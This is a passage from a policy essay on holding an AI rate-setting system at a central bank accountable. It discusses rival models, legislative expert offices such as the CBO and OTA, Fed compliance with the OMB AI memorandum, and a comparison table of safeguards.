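| Pay growth of 4 per cent instead of 5 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
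| Without a news report that the finance minister opposes a rise | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.25 |

The system's proposed half-point rise depends heavily on pay growth, which is initially estimated at 5 per cent. In further reruns, the proposed rise shrinks to a quarter-point once pay growth is below 4.5 per cent. If later revisions to the estimate have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, there is about a 16 per cent chance that the true figure is that low. An error in the pay data is therefore a possible but unlikely explanation for the half-point rise.

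The rival model had looked like the cautious choice until the auditor reran it without the minister's remarks. The remarks may have pushed the model towards the answer he wanted. Or the model may have learned that ministers talk this way before they raise taxes, which would slow inflation. The rerun shows that the remarks affected the result, but it doesn't show whether they should have.

The committee votes for 4.5 per cent, and parliament gets the file the next day. Its members can ask the governor why she accepted a forecast that relied so much on one early figure, and the university why its model uses political news. They can also ask each committee member which inflation forecast he or she found more convincing. Without the safeguards, parliament would have had only one number and an after-the-fact explanation of it.

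Overseers still can't find out what inflation would have been if the interest rate had stayed at 4 per cent, so they can't test the rival's forecast for an unchanged rate. If inflation is 2.7 per cent a year later, the system's forecast for a 4.5 per cent rate was closer than the rival's, but the two differed by only 0.4 points, and year-ahead forecasts often miss by more than that. Both models could also have overlooked the same problem, such as a hidden weakness in the banks. No rerun can settle whether λ should be 0.5, which is a question for parliament itself.

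### Experts who work for the legislature

Few legislators could learn this much from two tables without help. Congress faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it depended largely on the president's staff for budget figures. In 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which now employs around 275 people and costs roughly $70 million a year. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director, and the office makes no policy recommendations.

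The CBO has contradicted governments of both parties. In 1994, when Democrats controlled Congress, it estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add $74 billion to the deficit over six years. His administration had promised a reduction of $59 billion. In 2017, under a Republican Congress, it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance within a decade. Some members of the House responded by proposing to abolish 89 CBO jobs, but the House rejected the proposal.

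The Congressional Budget Office already forecasts interest rates and publishes comparisons of its past forecasts with what happened, but it doesn't judge each Federal Reserve decision. A unit of 20 economists and engineers could judge each decision made by a rate-setting system for perhaps $6 million a year, assuming $300,000 per person. That might not be enough to keep good engineers.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology from the 1970s. A board with equal numbers from each party and each chamber oversaw it. In 1984 the OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who had seen classified material. The paper concluded that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The Pentagon demanded that the OTA withdraw the paper, but the OTA refused after outside experts reviewed it. So a legislature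 can get an independent opinion on a technology whose details its members cannot see or follow.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after Republicans won both chambers and promised to cut spending. The agency cost about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its studies duplicated other work and often came out too late to affect a vote. An 18-month study would suit the decision to adopt a rate-setting system or renew its authority, but not the rate decisions themselves, which recur every six or seven weeks. The closure also shows how easily a legislature can give up its own expertise, since few voters notice.

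### Better debate or more power

Expert advice changes nothing if the central bank can ignore it. Scholars have argued about this over a proposal unrelated to AI. In *The Power of Coordination and Deliberation*, the economic historian Éric Monnet defends his plan for a European Credit Council, which would give the European Parliament independent expertise on how the ECB's policies affect lending and fit with other public policies. Parliament could then present the ECB with detailed alternatives but not give it orders, because Monnet wants the bank to be able to respond quickly and wants to keep politicians from using interest rates to win elections.

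Leah Downey, one of the critics he answers, objects that democracy needs power more than good discussion. A central bank could take part in an excellent debate and then do as it liked. She points to Fed Listens, a 2019 consultation in which officials toured the country to hear from the public and academics. The Fed did not invite Congress, though only Congress could have forced it to change course. Downey wants legislators to guide policy regularly and leave officials discretion within that guidance. She expects better debate to follow, because people look for information when they have a decision to make.

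Monnet replies that a council discussing detailed policy options with Parliament is quite different from a listening tour. He argues that the ECB can't simply disregard Parliament's opinion, because the EU's Court of Justice may consider it when judging whether the bank has justified its actions. He also doubts that legal power alone achieves much. France reorganised its credit system after the Second World War without changing the central bank's charter, while Britain gave its government legal control of the Bank of England in 1946 but reformed its financial system less. Voters rarely elect anyone for a programme on interest rates, so representatives have to work out what their supporters' values imply once a problem arises.

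Monnet's case is reasonable for a committee of people, who can read an argument from Parliament and change their minds. It is much weaker if a machine has binding authority, because an argument can affect the machine's decisions only if someone with the power to change the machine agrees. Downey's remedy is also incomplete, since a legislature that can order a change but has no experts won't know what to order. For a rate-setting system, something like Monnet's council could run the rival model, and legislators could use the results when they set λ or decide whether to keep the system. This would give legislators more influence over monetary policy than Monnet wants.

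### What the Fed must already do

The Fed's own use of AI is subject to a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* explains that the memorandum covers independent regulatory agencies. Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risks.

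The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, from October 2025, commits the Board of Governors to registering every use of AI, validating models before regular use, and recording its risk decisions and exemptions. The Board's chief AI officer must approve any high-impact use. These are several of the safeguards described above, but the officer works for the Board, and the Board reports to OMB. This leaves supervision to the president's budget office, and a president may want lower rates. Congress could require the Board to send it the same records.

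The public can read the results in the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025*. One entry describes a machine-learning tool that the Division of Monetary Affairs has used since September 2019. The tool combines several methods to estimate the probability of "a economic event" in the next twelve months. According to the entry, staff built it themselves using internal bond-market data, and the Board does not consider it high-impact. The column for explaining why it is not high-impact contains only "n/a". A legislator reading the entry can't tell which event the tool predicts, how often it has been right or whether any FOMC member sees the result. The Board left the section on risk management empty because it had reported no uses that affected rights or safety.

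A system that proposed the policy rate might not count as high-impact either. The Board first asks whether a use could serve as a principal basis for a decision, and this one could. But OMB's definition mainly covers effects on matters such as people's rights, safety and access to services, and a policy rate affects everyone's borrowing costs without deciding anyone's application. The Board's own staff would decide whether the system counted as high-impact.

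On 30 October 2026 the Board changed "AI" to "super intelligence" on its programme page, citing a presidential order, and posted the Federal Reserve's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*. It must file such a plan every two years and update the inventory at least once a year. Such controls have a drawback, since security measures can leave staff with slightly outdated technology, according to Fed governor Christopher Waller, as reported in American Banker's *Fed's Waller says AI at central bank has strict guardrails*.

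A group of central banks from the Americas, including the Fed, wrote the BIS guidance in January 2025, and it is not binding. Its ten suggested actions include setting up a committee from several departments, keeping an inventory, monitoring AI tools and reporting anomalies. It also recommends "three lines of defence": the staff who use a tool manage its risks, risk specialists check them, and internal auditors check both. All three groups work for the central bank. The guidance would therefore help a governor who wanted to control her own models, but a legislature would still depend on what she chose to disclose. BIS also advises that central banks often do best to start with internal uses that are not critical to their functions, which would make rate setting one of the last uses.

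### Proposals for the Fed and the Bank of England

Hetzel, who spent more than 40 years as an economist at the Richmond Fed, wants Congress to be able to judge the Fed's decisions while they still matter. He proposes that the FOMC publish transcripts after about three months instead of five years, follow an explicit rule, and explain policy simply enough for congressional committee staff to assess it. He argues that a chair can now blame every recession or burst of inflation on some special outside factor. If the committee had a stated rule, the chair would have to discuss whether the rule was at fault.

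Hetzel's plan is only a proposal, and earlier publication could make the FOMC's discussions stiffer, as happened after the committee first agreed to release transcripts. He favours the rule with changes in growth because he thinks it describes the Fed's success under Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan, which other economists explain differently. But his point about excuses applies well to a machine, because engineers can answer every failure by saying they have since updated the model. A published rule for judging the model would make that excuse harder to use.

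Castañeda and Romero ask in *Opening the Black-Box of Central Banks* whether readers could name any member of the Bank of England's committee other than the governor. In 2021 the Bank's central forecast was that inflation would peak at 4 to 5 per cent, but it reached 11.1 per cent. They point out that a broad measure of money had been growing at an annualised rate of more than 19 per cent in mid-2020. A rival model that tracked money growth might have predicted the higher inflation, although such models have also been misleading when the velocity of money changed.

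Castañeda and Romero propose combining central bank independence with "procedural accountability", a term that usually means judging officials by how they reached a decision. For a rate-setting system, an overseer might ask whether staff had checked the data, run the rival model and recorded their changes. British rate-setters already do something close to this when they explain their votes in individual reports to Parliament. Greene (2026), in *Annual Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, wrote in February that the risk of persistent inflation had outweighed the risk of weak demand over the past year. Her colleague Alan Taylor (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, described continuing disinflation and growing slack in the labour market in the months up to February. Members of Parliament can ask each of them to respond to the other's account.

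However, procedure can replace judgement. *Reconciling Independence and Accountability at the European Central Bank* argues that more transparency, more channels of accountability and more court cases have not resolved the conflict between independence and accountability at the ECB. A central bank could likewise file every hash, log and audit on time without anyone knowing whether its interest rate was sensible. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, add that people often confuse accountability with transparency, and that accountability should include the power to sanction a central bank that misses its goals. Neither Castañeda and Romero's idea nor Monnet's council is in force.

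### Comparing the safeguards

The evidence for most of these measures comes from other settings, because no central bank is known to have used them on a system that sets rates.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the goal, data and model version | Hidden changes to the goal or the model | Traders learn more about how the bank decides | Hashes reliably detect altered files, but don't show that a model follows its stated goal |
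| Recording every run and human change | Staff choosing a convenient result, or nobody knowing who changed what | Storage, staff time and more guarded experiments | The Robodebt inquiry shows the value of internal records; no test on rate setting |
| Independent audit | Faults that users can't see, and updates that alter the trade-off | Specialist staff, access to secrets and slower updates | Bernanke found real faults at the Bank of England, after inflation had peaked |
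| Trial runs | Erratic proposals and faults that appear in use | Years of delay, which start again with each new version | A two-year trial would miss a fault affecting 5 per cent of meetings 44 per cent of the time |
| Rival models | Dependence on one model or supplier | A second team, and possible confusion when the models disagree | Kim and colleagues found that language models often share errors, so the rival must differ in kind |
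| Experts in the legislature | Legislators who can't interpret the results | Several million dollars a year, and exposure to budget cuts | The CBO has contradicted both parties; Congress closed the OTA |
| A council whose findings legislators can act on | Advice that the central bank can ignore | More political pressure on interest rates | Historical cases and argument; nobody has tried it with AI |
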